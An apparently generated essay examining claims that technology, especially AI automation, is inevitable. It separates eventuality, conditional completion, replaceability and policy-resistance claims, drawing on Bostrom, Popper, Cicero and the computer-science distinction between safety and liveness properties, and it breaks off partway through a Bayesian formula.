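# Claims that technological progress is inevitable, and whether they can be tested

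## What people mean when they call a technology inevitable

Technological inevitability is the idea that a given technology will arrive whatever anyone decides about it. Sociologists and historians have argued over versions of it for at least a century, and people now raise it constantly in disputes about artificial intelligence, often to argue that holding the technology back is futile. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate every job in the economy, states the idea unusually bluntly.

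Barnett and colleagues begin by arguing that AI developers have no real choice between building autonomous agents that do a whole job and building tools that help a human worker do it. They think somebody will build the agents because agents would be so much more useful than tools, so a developer can only decide whether to speed this up or leave it to others. For example, a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand autonomous robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Their argument rests on a much broader claim about history, that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it chooses now, because physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than to the more familiar captain of a ship, because barriers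 can hold the water up for a while but can't keep it from the valley floor.

Barnett and colleagues base the historical claim on two observations. First, inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at nearly the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium. Second, societies with no contact end up with similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had developed apart from his for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farming, cities on a grid, currency, the concept of zero and tax officials. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare this with the eye, which evolved much the same camera-like design separately in vertebrates and in the group that includes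 octopuses. On this view, inventors move along a "tech tree" that nobody designed, in which each invention depends on earlier ones.

An obvious objection to claims of inevitability is that people have stopped some technologies, and Barnett and colleagues consider two cases. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas do the same work at nearly the same cost. Human cloning looks to them like a genuine counterexample, but they think it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge, and only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. They end up defending a narrower claim than the one they began with: efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They concede that bans can delay even such a technology, but they don't think people can forgo it entirely.

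### An older and wider idea

In 1922, the Columbia University sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", an article for which they had searched the records of science for discoveries that several people made independently. *Progression of the Inevitable* (Kevin Kelly, 2009) quotes one of their examples: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" The inevitability suggested here is conditional, since the railroad and the motor must already exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's much later completion conjecture is also conditional, because it applies only if research continues.

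In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner argued that the steam-mill came after the hand-mill because technology advances along "one and only one grand avenue". But he thought the sequence holds only for societies that want to develop productive technology, and he described his evidence as enough for a plausible case but well short of a proof.

Kelly, a writer on technology, argues that the general direction of technology is inevitable but the details are not. He thinks some kind of incandescent electric light bulb was bound to be invented, though not necessarily one with a carbonised bamboo filament. He grants that a strict proof would require rerunning history to see whether the same inventions appeared.

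Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement of mostly online technologists who want technology to advance as fast as possible. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces its public launch to a May 2022 tweet by the pseudonymous Beff Jezos. Two months later, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) tried to ground the movement in physics. They argue that thermodynamics favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy, so the universe tends towards larger and smarter civilisations, and people should help it along. They call this following the "will of the universe", and they think accurate control of such a chaotic system from the top is "practically impossible". A movement manifesto quoted in Michelle Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising* says outright that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped".

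People who aren't accelerationists also talk this way. In *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, the historian G. Pascal Zachary (2026) complains that virtually every influential American who speaks about AI presents it as, at some level, out of control. Academic specialists mostly take the opposite view and study how societies shape their technologies. Zachary quotes the technology scholar Langdon Winner, who noticed the same gap some 25 years earlier. According to Winner, nearly everyone outside the universities believed that people "must scramble to catch up with developments" whose course lay beyond their judgement.

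### Inventing, building and deploying

Calling a technology inevitable can mean that it is certain to be invented, built or deployed. Inventing it means finding a way to do something and showing that it can work. Building it, here, means producing a version good enough and cheap enough to be worth having. Deploying it means putting it into use, usually on some scale. Long gaps can separate these stages. Heilbroner's example is Hero of Alexandria's steam engine, which existed in antiquity as an expensive toy, many centuries before anyone ran a mill on steam. An economical steam engine needs large iron cylinders cast with tolerable accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble getting a piston to fit one. A metal-working trade and the beginnings of a machine-tool industry had to exist before industrial steam power could.

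Deployment also depends on whether anyone wants the technology. Interchangeable parts, which Heilbroner also discusses, appeared first in France and then independently in England, but did not catch on in either country because neither the government nor the market had much use for them. They succeeded in America, where the government backed them, labour was expensive and no guild traditions stood in the way. Heilbroner concluded that the general level of technology may follow a path of its own, while the way people use it reflects their society.

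The inventor Danny Hillis gave Kevin Kelly rough numbers for how few people take an invention from idea to adoption. Tens of thousands of people may have the idea at about the same time. Fewer than one in ten imagine how to do it, one in ten of those work through the practical details, and one in ten of those get a design to work for very long. Usually just one person gets the culture to adopt the invention. The figures are illustrative and nobody measured them, but Kelly sensibly concludes that an idea becomes less inevitable as it becomes more specific. Someone could be quite sure that an idea will occur to somebody and still doubt that a particular product will sell.

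The word *innovation* adds to the confusion because it sometimes means a new idea and sometimes a new product on the market. *Innovation Without the Word* (2013), a study of Ogburn's work, notes that economists have recently concentrated on innovation as "commercialized invention", which begins roughly where the inventor's work ends.

A capability also differs from its use. A capability is something people could do with a technology once it exists, whether or not they do it. For example, a state with nuclear weapons can destroy a city, and one can predict that more states will acquire that capability without predicting that any of them will use it.

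Barnett and colleagues move between these levels. They write that agents able to replace workers "will inevitably be created", which is a claim about building. They also expect "the automation of virtually all human jobs", but that depends on deployment, which requires employers to adopt the agents and governments to allow them. In several of their historical cases, authorities tried to contain a technology that already existed, rather than prevent its invention. Catholic monarchies tried to control the printing press, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s.

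### Two senses of technological determinism

Scholars usually discuss these matters under the heading of technological determinism, a label that covers two separate ideas.

People who call a technology inevitable sometimes mean that technology shapes society. In *Does Technology Drive History?*, Smith (1994) asks how far, and by what means, a society's technology determines its political, social, economic and cultural forms. The modern argument goes back to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord, and the steam-mill a society with an industrial capitalist.

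The other idea is that technology follows a fixed course of its own, so what people invent, and in what order, depends little on what their society wants. This is what people mean when they call a technology inevitable.

Heilbroner asked separately why technology develops in the sequence it does and how a given technology affects the people who live with it. On the second question, he recommended what the philosopher William James had called "soft determinism". He was confident that a society of computers would have technicians and bureaucrats, but he did not think anyone could say whether it would have capitalists or commissars.

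Textbooks are less careful to separate claims about technology's effects from claims about its origins. LibreTexts' *Ogburn's Theory*, for example, introduces technological determinism as the theory that a society's technology drives its social structure and cultural values, but then describes "hard" determinists as people who think technology develops independently of social concerns. A student could easily conclude that evidence for one of these claims is evidence for the other.

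People often hold one without the other. Zachary discusses an October 2025 video lecture by Bernie Sanders, the US senator, who treats it as settled that AI and robotics will transform the country. But Sanders insists that the result for workers depends on policy, and proposes a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy. Zachary calls this a deterministic view of AI, but it is deterministic only about the technology's arrival and hardly about its consequences. The reverse is just as coherent. For example, the steam engine might have been a lucky accident that, once it existed, remade every society it touched.

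In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago says he thinks "determinism" is too mild a word for the essay's view. Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, named his alternative after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. He defines technocalvinism as the view that technology is the only force that matters, that people have no control over its development, and that nobody is therefore at fault for speeding up something harmful. Barnett and colleagues do not quite make the last claim, which is a moral one. They argue that full automation would be good, without saying that nobody would be responsible if it caused harm.

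### Why the missing date matters

Barnett and colleagues give no year for full automation. Innovation appears to offer a choice of "what to invent, how to invent it, and when", they write, but their thesis removes most of the freedom over what and how, while leaving the timing largely open. The tech tree sets only the earliest date for an invention, since nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses. They come closest to a deadline when they remark that inventions follow quickly once the prerequisites are in place. By their estimate, enough computing power for OpenAI's language model GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later. But that delay can be counted only from the arrival of the last prerequisite, and the essay doesn't list what full automation still lacks.

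Others in this tradition also leave the timing open. Heilbroner denied that his sequence would let anyone "lay down future timetables" of discovery, although he thought scientists could say something general about capabilities 25 or even 50 years ahead. Beff Jezos and bayeslord object that over-regulation slows progress, which concedes that policy can change the speed. Kelly is a partial exception. He holds that the transistor, the laser and many other inventions were inevitable in roughly the period when they appeared, but he says this in hindsight. For a view of invention in general, he cites the inventor Jay Walker, who says it is mostly a matter "of when, not if".

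An undated claim is a prediction that something will happen, with no deadline. A pause is a temporary stop to a defined kind of research, by agreement, law or withdrawal of funds, and its purpose is to change when things happen. Suppose, with invented dates, that full automation would come in 2045 if nobody interfered and in 2055 if there were a pause. The sentence "full automation will come" is true either way, but the ten-year difference matters enormously to someone who needs the time to prepare, or who is waiting for a cure that only the new machines could find.

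A person can accept the undated claim and still want a pause, such as the one some people now propose for AI research. Concluding that a pause is pointless requires a further premise, perhaps that the delay would be too short to be useful. Barnett and colleagues would rather hurry because automation could bring medical cures that greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today. That is an argument about whether delay is desirable, and it would be just as strong if full automation were merely likely rather than inevitable.

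Restraint means deciding not to develop or deploy a technology that could be built, whether temporarily or permanently. Human cloning is an example of restraint in development, if Barnett and colleagues are right that it has been feasible for about a generation. American nuclear power is an example of restraint in deployment, since the country knew how to build reactors and nearly stopped building them. A pause differs from restraint in that it is always temporary and can begin before anyone knows how to build the technology. Barnett and colleagues rule out only permanent restraint, and only for technologies with overwhelming advantages. They don't estimate how long people could delay such a technology.

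## Four claims that the word "inevitable" can express

Two people who call a technology inevitable may mean different things. One may mean only that it will exist some day, and the other that no law could delay it by more than a year or two. To state such claims precisely, let T be the date on which the technology arrives, with T infinite if it never does. Let ε be a small probability, such as 5%, and δ a delay too short to matter, such as two years. "Inevitable" can then express at least four claims.

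- An eventuality claim is that the technology will exist at some time: P(T < ∞) ≥ 1 − ε.
- A conditional completion claim is that the technology will exist at some time if research continues: P(T < ∞ | R) ≥ 1 − ε, where R stands for research continuing.
- A replaceability claim is that removing any one inventor, firm or country would delay the technology by little. For each actor i, E[T(−i)] − E[T] ≤ δ, where T(−i) is the date of arrival without that actor and E means the expected, or average, value.
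- A policy-resistance claim is that no policy in a stated set would delay the technology by more than δ. For each policy π in the set, P(T(π) ≤ T + δ) ≥ 1 − ε, where T(π) is the date of arrival under the policy and T the date without it.

The replaceability claim compares average arrival dates. If there is even a 1% chance that the technology never arrives, the average date is infinite, and the difference between two infinite averages is undefined. The claim can compare median dates instead, provided that the technology is more likely than not to arrive in both cases.

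A policy-resistance claim depends heavily on which policies are in the set. Almost every technology will qualify if the set contains only open letters, but far fewer will if it includes a treaty with inspectors and prison sentences. A technology can also qualify without ever arriving. For example, no law will delay a perpetual-motion machine, because nobody can build one.

### Certain to come, and still easy to delay

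Someone who thinks that no policy could buy much time needs the policy-resistance claim, and it does not follow from any of the others.

Suppose a technology that does not yet exist has a 10% chance of arriving each year. It will arrive eventually with probability 1, after ten years on average. If a treaty cuts the yearly chance to 1%, the technology will still arrive with probability 1, but the average wait will be a hundred years, with an even chance of waiting at least 69 years or so. The eventuality claim is true in both cases, even though the treaty makes the expected wait much longer.

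Conditional completion doesn't help either. A tunnel will reach the other side of the mountain if the diggers keep digging, but that doesn't show what will happen if their money runs out.

Replaceability looks more promising, since it at least concerns what happens when somebody stops. If ten companies in one country were all within six months of finishing the same machine, removing any one of them would delay it by a few months at most, yet a law that bound all ten might delay it by a decade. The philosopher David Lewis called two causes redundant when either alone would have produced the effect, but the effect would not have happened without at least one of them. In a master's thesis for Central European University, Bakaiev discusses a historical case of this kind, the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo in 1914. Six assassins planned to kill the Archduke that day, and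 Gavrilo Princip succeeded only after two of the others had failed. Arresting Princip that morning might have changed little, whereas cancelling the visit would have saved the Archduke, at least for that day.

Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), describes something similar among countries. In the past, when one country or culture adopted policies that stopped growth, development continued elsewhere, and the countries that kept going eventually became strong enough to invade the one that had stopped or force it to reform. Bostrom also considers a possible world order with only one independent agent at the top, which would have no outside competitor, so its decision to stop might last. The fact that each actor is replaceable would therefore not settle whether anyone could get all of them to stop together.

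Barnett and colleagues make several of these claims in their essay on automation. They make a replaceability claim when they say that somebody else will build the agents if one developer refuses, and their stream analogy illustrates eventuality. They come closest to claiming policy resistance when they say that American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years. Even if that is right, it supports policy resistance only for restrictions of that sort, and only with a δ of about five years. They also concede that bans can delay even a powerful technology, so they are not defending policy resistance for AI.

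The same distinctions clarify what their critics deny. In a reply on the Cosmos Institute's blog, Luke Drago grants that most technologies depend on earlier ones, and that nobody could have invented the internet before the industrial revolution, but he holds that "we can steer technology". These views are compatible, because a technology's prerequisites determine only how early it can arrive. Drago also suggests that there may be competitive alternatives to full automation. This is a different disagreement, because if he is right, full automation might never happen, even without a policy against it.

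### Bostrom's completion conjecture

A longer essay, also called *The Future of Humanity*, contains probably the most carefully worded conditional completion claim, which Bostrom (2009) calls the Technological Completion Conjecture.

The conjecture begins with the condition "If scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", which refers to research in general rather than research on any particular machine. "Effectively" presumably means that a few hobbyists working after civilization collapsed would not count as continued effort.

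The next phrase in the conjecture is "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Because the conjecture is about capabilities, it does not depend on any one design succeeding. Bostrom calls a technology possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints, so anyone applying the conjecture to a particular machine has to show that the machine is possible. He recommends what Eric Drexler, a theorist of nanotechnology, called theoretical applied science, which uses computer simulations and established physical laws to work out the properties of systems that nobody can build yet. He admits that this will not settle every case. The words "important" and "basic" also leave room for argument about whether an unbuilt technology is a real exception or too minor to matter.

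The last words are that these capabilities "will be obtained", and no date follows.

Bostrom says the conjecture is not true by definition, and describes two ways it could be false. Some capability might require a technology that is physically possible but too difficult for people to develop, however long they tried. Or it might require a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues. He thinks such neglect is unlikely to last forever, because people might reach the capability by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding might make the direct route so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed".

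The conjecture assumes that research does not effectively cease, so it cannot be evidence that nobody could stop research. Bostrom points out that a person can accept the conjecture and still expect research to end before the work is complete. For example, someone might be 99% sure that a technology will arrive if research continues, but only 60% sure that research will continue. If the technology cannot arrive otherwise, they should put its chance of arriving at about 59%.

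A ban on one field is a harder case for critics of inevitability. Work in other fields would continue, so the conjecture's condition would still hold, and the conjecture implies that the banned capability will eventually arrive. A ban that succeeded forever would make the conjecture false in the second way Bostrom describes. His argument about tiny efforts seems stronger for neglect than for prohibition, because a ban is meant to stop the curious graduate student who could work freely in a neglected field. But as the general level of technology rises, more people can do the banned work, which makes the ban harder to enforce. The conjecture sets no time limit, so a ban that lasted two centuries would be compatible with it.

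Bostrom leaves open the order in which technologies appear, as well as the timing. He allows that steering research money could bring some capabilities sooner, and he says that the results for humanity may depend on the order. His view is much weaker than that of Barnett and colleagues, who think the order is roughly fixed. Bostrom even considers his view consistent with the possibility that a second run of history might have had no Industrial Revolution, only a slow trickle of inventions. Obtaining a capability also doesn't mean that people will use it in any particular way, or at all.

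Bostrom argues that a long-run outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it, and compares forecasting to following a traveller. It may be very hard to say where she will be an hour after setting out, but easy to say that she will have reached her destination after five. This is a fair answer to people who think the distant future must be less predictable than the near one. However, one could check after five hours whether the traveller had arrived, and the conjecture has no such deadline. In the shorter essay, Bostrom asks people who doubt that certain technologies will ever exist whether they mean "Not even in fifty years?", and then raises the figure to two hundred years and to ten thousand. Each extension makes the eventuality claim more believable, at least if humanity survives that long, but none is evidence that a pause would fail to delay a technology by fifty years.

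Philosophers of science make a similar conditional claim about discoveries. Kidd (2015) examines a definition on which a correct scientific result is inevitable if any other properly resourced and rigorous investigation of the same subject would have contained or implied it. The words "properly resourced" limit the claim, much like the opening condition in Bostrom's conjecture, so an investigation that nobody funds does not count against it. Kidd adds that the standards for an adequate inquiry also have a history and might have turned out differently.

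### Bulbs and filaments

Whether a technology looks inevitable also depends on how precisely one describes it. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kevin Kelly contrasts the electric bulb with its bamboo filament. Using Danny Hillis's rough numbers, he puts the chance that someone would get a light bulb to catch on at 100%, and the chance that it would be Thomas Edison at about one in 10,000. The bulb is a safer prediction than the filament. Every bamboo-filament bulb is an electric bulb, so an electric bulb must be at least as probable as a bamboo-filament one and must arrive at least as early.

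A forecaster can exploit this by making the description vaguer. "Someone will make light from electricity" is safer than "someone will make an incandescent bulb", because an arc lamp would do. "People will find better ways to see at night" is safer still, but of little use to an investor deciding whether to buy shares in a gas company. In information theory, a statement with probability P carries −log₂ P bits of information if it turns out true. A correct call on a coin toss carries one bit, and a correct forecast that was 99% certain beforehand carries about 0.014.

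The details that a vague description leaves out may be the ones people care about most. Kelly retells the physicist Spencer Weart's comparison of nuclear research during the Second World War. Six teams, three of them American and the others in France, Germany and the Soviet Union, independently found the four-factor formula, which engineers use to work out the critical mass for a chain reaction. They used different notation and assumptions, and disagreed about how much the formula mattered. Four teams mostly ignored it as theory. The other two used it in their experiments, and one of them built the bomb. Someone could have predicted that physicists would find the formula without knowing which country would get the weapon. Kelly firmly believes the formula was inevitable, but accepts that such details often matter more to us than the inevitable part.

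In *De Fato* (44 BC), Cicero compares the statement that Scipio will die with the statement that Scipio will die at night, in bed, at an enemy's hand. He holds that if both are true, they are equally true. But anyone could know the first in advance, since all men die, while people could learn the second only once it happened. A vaguer description makes the future easier to predict, but no more fixed. People who can predict something confidently may mistake their confidence for evidence that it is hard to change.

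Whether a policy has worked depends partly on how broadly we describe the technology. If a treaty banned bamboo filaments for fifty years and people lit their homes with tungsten instead, it would have delayed the bamboo bulb without delaying electric light. Anyone who claims that a pause in AI research would succeed or fail has to say whether it is meant to delay a particular kind of system or any machine that could do the same work.

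### Fate and the doctor

Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will come about whatever anyone does. It is easy to move from an eventuality claim to fatalism, and ancient philosophers had already identified the mistake in doing so. Cicero describes the idle argument, so called because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. According to this argument, if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, calling one will not change that. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

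Cicero adds that one can make the argument without the word "fate", by starting from the premise that "You will recover" has been true from all eternity. This version is closer to an eventuality claim, which is a statement that something will happen, with no mention of what makes it happen.

Chrysippus, a leading Stoic of the third century BC, believed that everything happens by fate and had to explain why people should still call doctors. He replied that some outcomes are fated only together with the acts that produce them. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it makes no sense to add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman". Likewise, the wrestler Milo could not wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. The English version of Cicero's text on the Logic Museum website calls such events "condestinate". Chrysippus thought that calling the doctor is as much fated as recovering. He did allow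 that some facts are simple, so that if the day of Socrates's death is already fixed, nothing Socrates does will change it.

A machine that somebody will build is much more like Milo's match than like Socrates's death, because it needs people to build it. A forecaster may be certain that it will exist precisely because thousands of engineers are going to spend years on it, but that forecast is no reason to think the machine would appear without their work. Kelly remarks that every inventor he has known, including those who reject technological determinism, rushes to get an idea out before somebody else does, and this rush is part of why the technology arrives on time.

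Barnett and colleagues do not act like fatalists either. They end their essay by asking readers to help "accelerate the inevitable" and advertising jobs for software engineers. The advertisement makes sense only if people can affect when the technology arrives.

Carneades, a sceptic who later led Plato's Academy, thought Chrysippus had not worked out his reply properly, and preferred a different attack on fate. He argued that if every event has earlier causes, then all events are connected, necessity brings everything about, and nothing is in our power. Since he held that something is in our power, he concluded that not everything happens by fate. This worry is reasonable. Chrysippus shows that the doctor makes a difference, but if fate also settles whether the patient calls the doctor, it isn't obvious that the patient has much of a choice.

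His reply may not answer a later version of the idle argument, which Hildebrandt finds in Alexander of Aphrodisias, a commentator on Aristotle who wrote around AD 200. Alexander considers the consequences of being wrong about determinism. If Stoic determinism is true and people disbelieve it, they come to no harm, because they will do what was necessary anyway. The dangerous mistake would be to believe in determinism when it is false, and so give up on things that effort could have changed. The same reasoning gives weaker support for trying a pause in technology in case policy resistance is false, because a pause that achieved nothing would still bring losses, perhaps of research and political effort. People therefore need some idea of how likely a pause is to work.

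### Necessity without fate

Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, applied a version of Carneades's worry to history. In *Historical Inevitability* (1954), he argued that if impersonal forces settle what happens, people cannot really choose, and it makes no sense to praise or blame them. He had delivered the work as a lecture titled "History as an Alibi", according to Wolfson College's record of it. His argument is a serious objection to anyone who treats history as an excuse. But it targets determinism in general, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for the kinds of inevitability that matter to a policy-maker.

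Yemima Ben-Menahem, a philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, offered a definition that avoids the dispute over free will. In *Historical contingency* (1997), she proposed that the more sensitive an outcome is to initial conditions, the more contingent and less necessary it is. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, while a marble balanced on a ridge rolls left or right depending on the slightest draught. Physical causes determine where both marbles go, but only the one in the bowl reaches its destination by necessity in this sense. Such necessity is also compatible with chance, because a marble pushed around the bowl by random gusts would still settle at the bottom.

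Scholars use the word "contingency" much more loosely than this. *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* quotes some who associate it with chance and unpredictability, and others who associate it with free will. Ben-Menahem's definition allows that people can make a difference without requiring a theory of how free they are. A company's managers might freely decide not to build a technology, and it might arrive in the same month because a rival built it. The managers had a real choice, but it had very little effect on when the technology arrived.

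In *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning*, Ben-Menahem argues that historians need statements about what would have happened otherwise to understand what it means for an event or a person to make a difference. Replaceability and policy resistance both depend on such statements. T(−i) is the date in a history without some actor, and T(π) is the date in a history with some policy, but nobody can observe history both with and without the actor or policy. An eventuality claim involves no such comparison, so it can be true of something fragile. For example, an inventor might be a week from finishing a device that nobody else would ever think of. The device will almost certainly exist, but a traffic accident that week could prevent it forever.

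The stream in the essay by Barnett and colleagues illustrates necessity as Ben-Menahem defines it well, since water from many points on a hillside ends up in the same valley. It doesn't show that an outcome can be insensitive to small changes but sensitive to large ones. A marble in a saucer, for example, stays there if someone taps the table but flies out if someone kicks it. *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009), a later chapter by Ben-Menahem, treats necessity and contingency as degrees of stability, which suits technology better than a choice between fixed and free. The stated set in a policy-resistance claim specifies how large a change the claimant has in mind.

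Clancy, who writes about research on innovation, argues that there are limits to path dependence, the degree to which early events fix which technologies come later. His essay first makes the case that path dependence is very strong, because there are vastly more ways of combining existing technologies than anyone could try, and inventors explore them haphazardly. That case is close to the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's view that almost any change to the past might have led somewhere radically different, which Clancy thinks goes too far. He is writing about which technologies people end up with, though, and a technology that would appear in almost every history could still come a century earlier in some than in others.

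## Why a prediction with no date is hard to refute

A Newsweek article about Kevin Kelly's later book *The Inevitable* described a future with screens everywhere and constant tracking as "coming no matter what". If that future has not arrived after thirty years, a believer can say it needs another thirty, and may be right.

The philosopher of science Karl Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, illustrated the problem with a spell. Suppose someone claims that a short Latin poem exists which, if you recite it in the right way at the right time and place, makes the Devil appear. One success would verify this claim, but no number of failures could refute it, because you might have used the wrong poem, or recited the right one at the wrong time or place. Popper called this a purely existential statement, a claim that something exists, with no limit on where or when.

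"There is a time at which somebody builds this machine" has the same form. One working machine would verify it, but no finite wait can refute it. Its negation, "there is no time at which anybody builds this machine", is a universal statement, which one machine would refute but no finite wait could verify. A sceptic who says a technology will never come therefore takes a risk that the believer avoids, because somebody could build it tomorrow.

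A prediction with a deadline can be refuted as well as confirmed. "Somebody will build this machine by 2050" covers a limited period, so by 2051 everyone can know whether it was true.

Popper called irrefutable statements metaphysical, but he didn't think they were meaningless or necessarily false. He believed the statement about the spell was false, though he said he couldn't reject it on the basis of observation. He also accepted that an existential statement can become testable as part of a larger theory. For example, chemists failed to find element 72 (hafnium) until Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties, which gave them a better idea of what to look for.

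### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists met the same asymmetry when they tried to prove that programs behave as they should. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. The paper defines a property as a set of such sequences and distinguishes two classes of property.

- A safety property means, informally, that some bad thing never happens. If a run σ violates a safety property P, then some finite opening part of the run, σᵢ, is already beyond repair: whatever sequence β follows, σᵢβ is not in P. An example is that two processes never enter a restricted piece of code at the same time.
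- A liveness property means, informally, that some good thing eventually happens. For every finite opening α there is some continuation β such that αβ is in P. An example is that the program eventually finishes.

A finite run of a program can violate a safety property but not a liveness property, because the good thing that a liveness property requires might still happen later. Alpern and Schneider quote Cicero's "While there's life there's hope" in a footnote on this point.

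The claim that a technology will eventually be built is what computer scientists call a liveness property, meaning that no finite period of observation can refute it. However many centuries have passed without the technology, one can always describe a future in which somebody builds it next year. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport notes in *Session 9 Liveness* that even a ridiculous deadline changes this. The claim that a program will finish within a billion years is a safety property, which can be refuted in finite time, because anyone who watched for a billion years would know whether the program had finished.

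Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so the two parts of a claim about technology can be examined separately. For example, someone might claim that a society will get the steam-mill, but only after the hand-mill. The order is a safety property, and a society that built steam-mills first would refute it. The arrival of the steam-mill is a liveness property, which no wait could refute, however long. Barnett and colleagues' claim that technologies come in roughly the same order is likewise easier to refute than their claim that full automation will come.

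The claim "once the prerequisites exist, somebody will make the invention" states what must happen first but sets no deadline. Alpern and Schneider discuss properties with the same structure, in which every event of one kind eventually leads to an event of another. An example is a guarantee that a system will eventually serve every request. These are also liveness properties.

The claim that a technology will eventually arrive if research continues resembles a liveness guarantee that holds only if a program treats its processes fairly. In one of Lamport's examples, several processes share a lock that only one can hold at a time. The lock keeps becoming free, but another process always takes it first, so one process waits forever. Weak fairness, which roughly requires a process to keep taking steps if it can, doesn't prevent this because the lock never stays free. Preventing it requires strong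 fairness, under which a step that becomes available infinitely often must eventually happen. A neglected technology might be in the same position as the waiting process if funding becomes available every few years but always goes to another project. "If research continues" might then be too weak a condition to guarantee that the technology arrives.

### Prophecies, laws and trends

Popper mainly attacked historicism, the doctrine that social scientists should prophesy the course of history so that politicians can adjust to it. He mostly had Marxism in mind. He objected that ordinary scientific predictions are conditional, while an unconditional prophecy is just a claim that something will happen. A physicist can predict that water will boil if someone heats the kettle enough, and an economist can predict that a black market will develop if goods are short, the state controls prices and nobody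 punishes illegal trading effectively.

Popper accepted that some prophecies are scientific. For example, a doctor can predict a rash by combining a conditional prediction, that a patient who has scarlet fever will develop a rash, with a diagnosis of scarlet fever. But he thought scientists could make such forecasts over long periods only for systems that are "well-isolated, stationary, and recurrent". Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because the solar system's motions repeat and empty space protects it from interference, whereas human society is neither repetitive nor isolated in this way.

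This objection does not apply to every claim of inevitability. Ogburn and Thomas's prediction about the electric railway, for example, was conditional. Mises Wire mentions a similar defense of Marx, that his predictions were conditional too. A conditional prediction becomes a prophecy when someone assumes that the conditions will hold for as long as necessary. For an unbuilt technology, those conditions include money, trained people and permission to do the work, and a pause would change at least one of them.

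Popper made a related distinction between laws and trends in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that a law is universal, whereas a trend is a fact about one stretch of history and may reverse when the conditions behind it change. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes Popper's example of Marx's trend towards accumulating means of production, which Popper would not expect to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. Popper thought historicism's central mistake was to treat trends as though they needed no conditions. He blamed a lack of imagination, because people can't picture the circumstances in which their favourite trend would stop.

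Defenders of inevitability can fairly reply that, as Popper accepted, a trend can persist as long as its conditions do. Barnett and colleagues also explain technological progress by physical constraints and economic incentives, rather than just extrapolating from past trends. The physical constraints are extremely stable, but the incentives depend on what governments tax, buy, subsidise and forbid, so critics and defenders can reasonably disagree about how long the incentives will last.

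Popper also had a more ambitious argument, which he thought refuted historicism outright. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets it out from the book's preface. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history, that no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction, and that historicism therefore fails.

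The argument depends mostly on the second step. Popper argued informally for it that if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Naimisha Forest gives the example of someone in 1957 with a clear idea of the internet and how it would work. That idea would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that his informal argument was not a proof, but said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

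Popper's argument works better against detailed forecasts than against undated claims, because people can predict that a problem will be solved without knowing the solution. In Kelly's example, they could predict the light bulb without knowing which filament it would use. Popper also limited his conclusion to historical developments that the growth of knowledge may influence, though that surely includes most new technology.

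His argument also counts against people who are sure that a technology will never come, since they can't know what future scientists will discover. It partly excuses leaving out the date, because an unforeseen shortcut or obstacle could move the arrival by decades. A forecaster who names a single year is probably claiming to know too much. But a forecaster who is unsure of the year can still say how likely the technology is to arrive in each decade, and the passing decades will then provide evidence for or against the forecast.

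### How much should waiting count?

Popper argued that no amount of waiting counts against a purely existential statement. In an infinite or large enough universe, he said, such a statement is "almost logically true", so its probability is 1 and no observation can reduce it. He used the spell to argue against philosophers, above all Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to measure how well evidence supports a theory by the theory's probability, because by that measure they would have to believe in the spell.

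His conclusion depends on starting from a probability of 1. Someone who starts a little lower can learn from waiting if they also give a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet.

Suppose a forecaster has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.9 that a technology will come and 0.1 that it never will. If the technology is coming, suppose its hazard rate is a constant h. The chance of waiting t years without seeing it is then e^(−ht), while the chance is 1 if the technology is never coming. By Bayes' rule, the credence that it will still come is

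P(comes | not yet after t years) = 0.9e^(−ht) / (0.9e^(−ht) + 0.1).

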